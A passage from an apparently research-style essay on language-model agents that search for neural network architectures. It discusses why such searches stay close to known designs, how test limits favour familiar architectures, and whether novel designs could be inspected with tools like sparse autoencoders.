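Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the difference in log perplexity is the difference in loss. The advantage on WikiText falls from 0.032 to 0.020 between the two sizes. The advantage in retrieval nearly disappears, while the common-sense result improves. Two sizes are too few to estimate a scaling exponent.

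These searches stay close to known designs partly because of the language models that run them. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) observes that the models' proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. When Liu and colleagues removed the agents' scientific backgrounds, the search found its best design after 22 of 80 rounds. With the backgrounds, it found a much better one in round 68. The narrowness therefore depends at least partly on how researchers instruct the models.

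Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, studied one agent over about 100 experiments on image networks. In the later stages, the agent built every proposal on the current best design. It repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly attribute this to their own rule, which kept a change only if it immediately improved the result. Such a rule rejects any design that needs several changes before it improves the result.

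The agent also rediscovered several established results, such as the value of making a network deeper rather than wider. This is weak evidence that efficient designs converge, because the agent had learned from human writing and, as Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge, may have been repeating patterns from its training data.

The test procedures favor familiar designs as well. ASI-ARCH stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues required each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. These limits are sensible for finding useful networks, but they exclude designs that would need new software or different chips to run fast. The searches therefore show that AI systems can make small improvements to known architectures, but provide little evidence about how many good designs exist that differ more from those architectures.

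### Performance, features and a design people can inspect

Even if a future architecture performed like a transformer, it might not learn similar features, and people might not understand its design. Researchers have to check each of these separately.

Similar performance on one measure doesn't guarantee similar performance on another. Liu and colleagues ran a second search that rewarded only better text prediction. It produced a network with much lower perplexity on one of two text datasets (46.4 compared with 52.3) but a lower retrieval score (26.7% compared with 29.8%).

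A few equations describe how the vector and the table in Context-First DeltaNet learn, so people can inspect its design. But to find out what a trained network has stored in its 1.3 billion weights, researchers would need the same tools they use on transformers.

Those tools might not work on a very different architecture. Sparse autoencoders take a vector of activations as input, usually one per token, and the language models that researchers have compared all have such vectors. In a network without them, researchers would first have to find where it stores information about the text, and knowing that its loss was as low as a transformer's would not help them find it.

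AI-run searches also produce written explanations of their designs. ASI-ARCH, for example, records a motivation for every proposal. These notes make an unfamiliar design easier to understand, but the stated reason may not be why the design works. Removing the new part and retraining the network is a better test. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied almost always proposed this test after a success, without being prompted.
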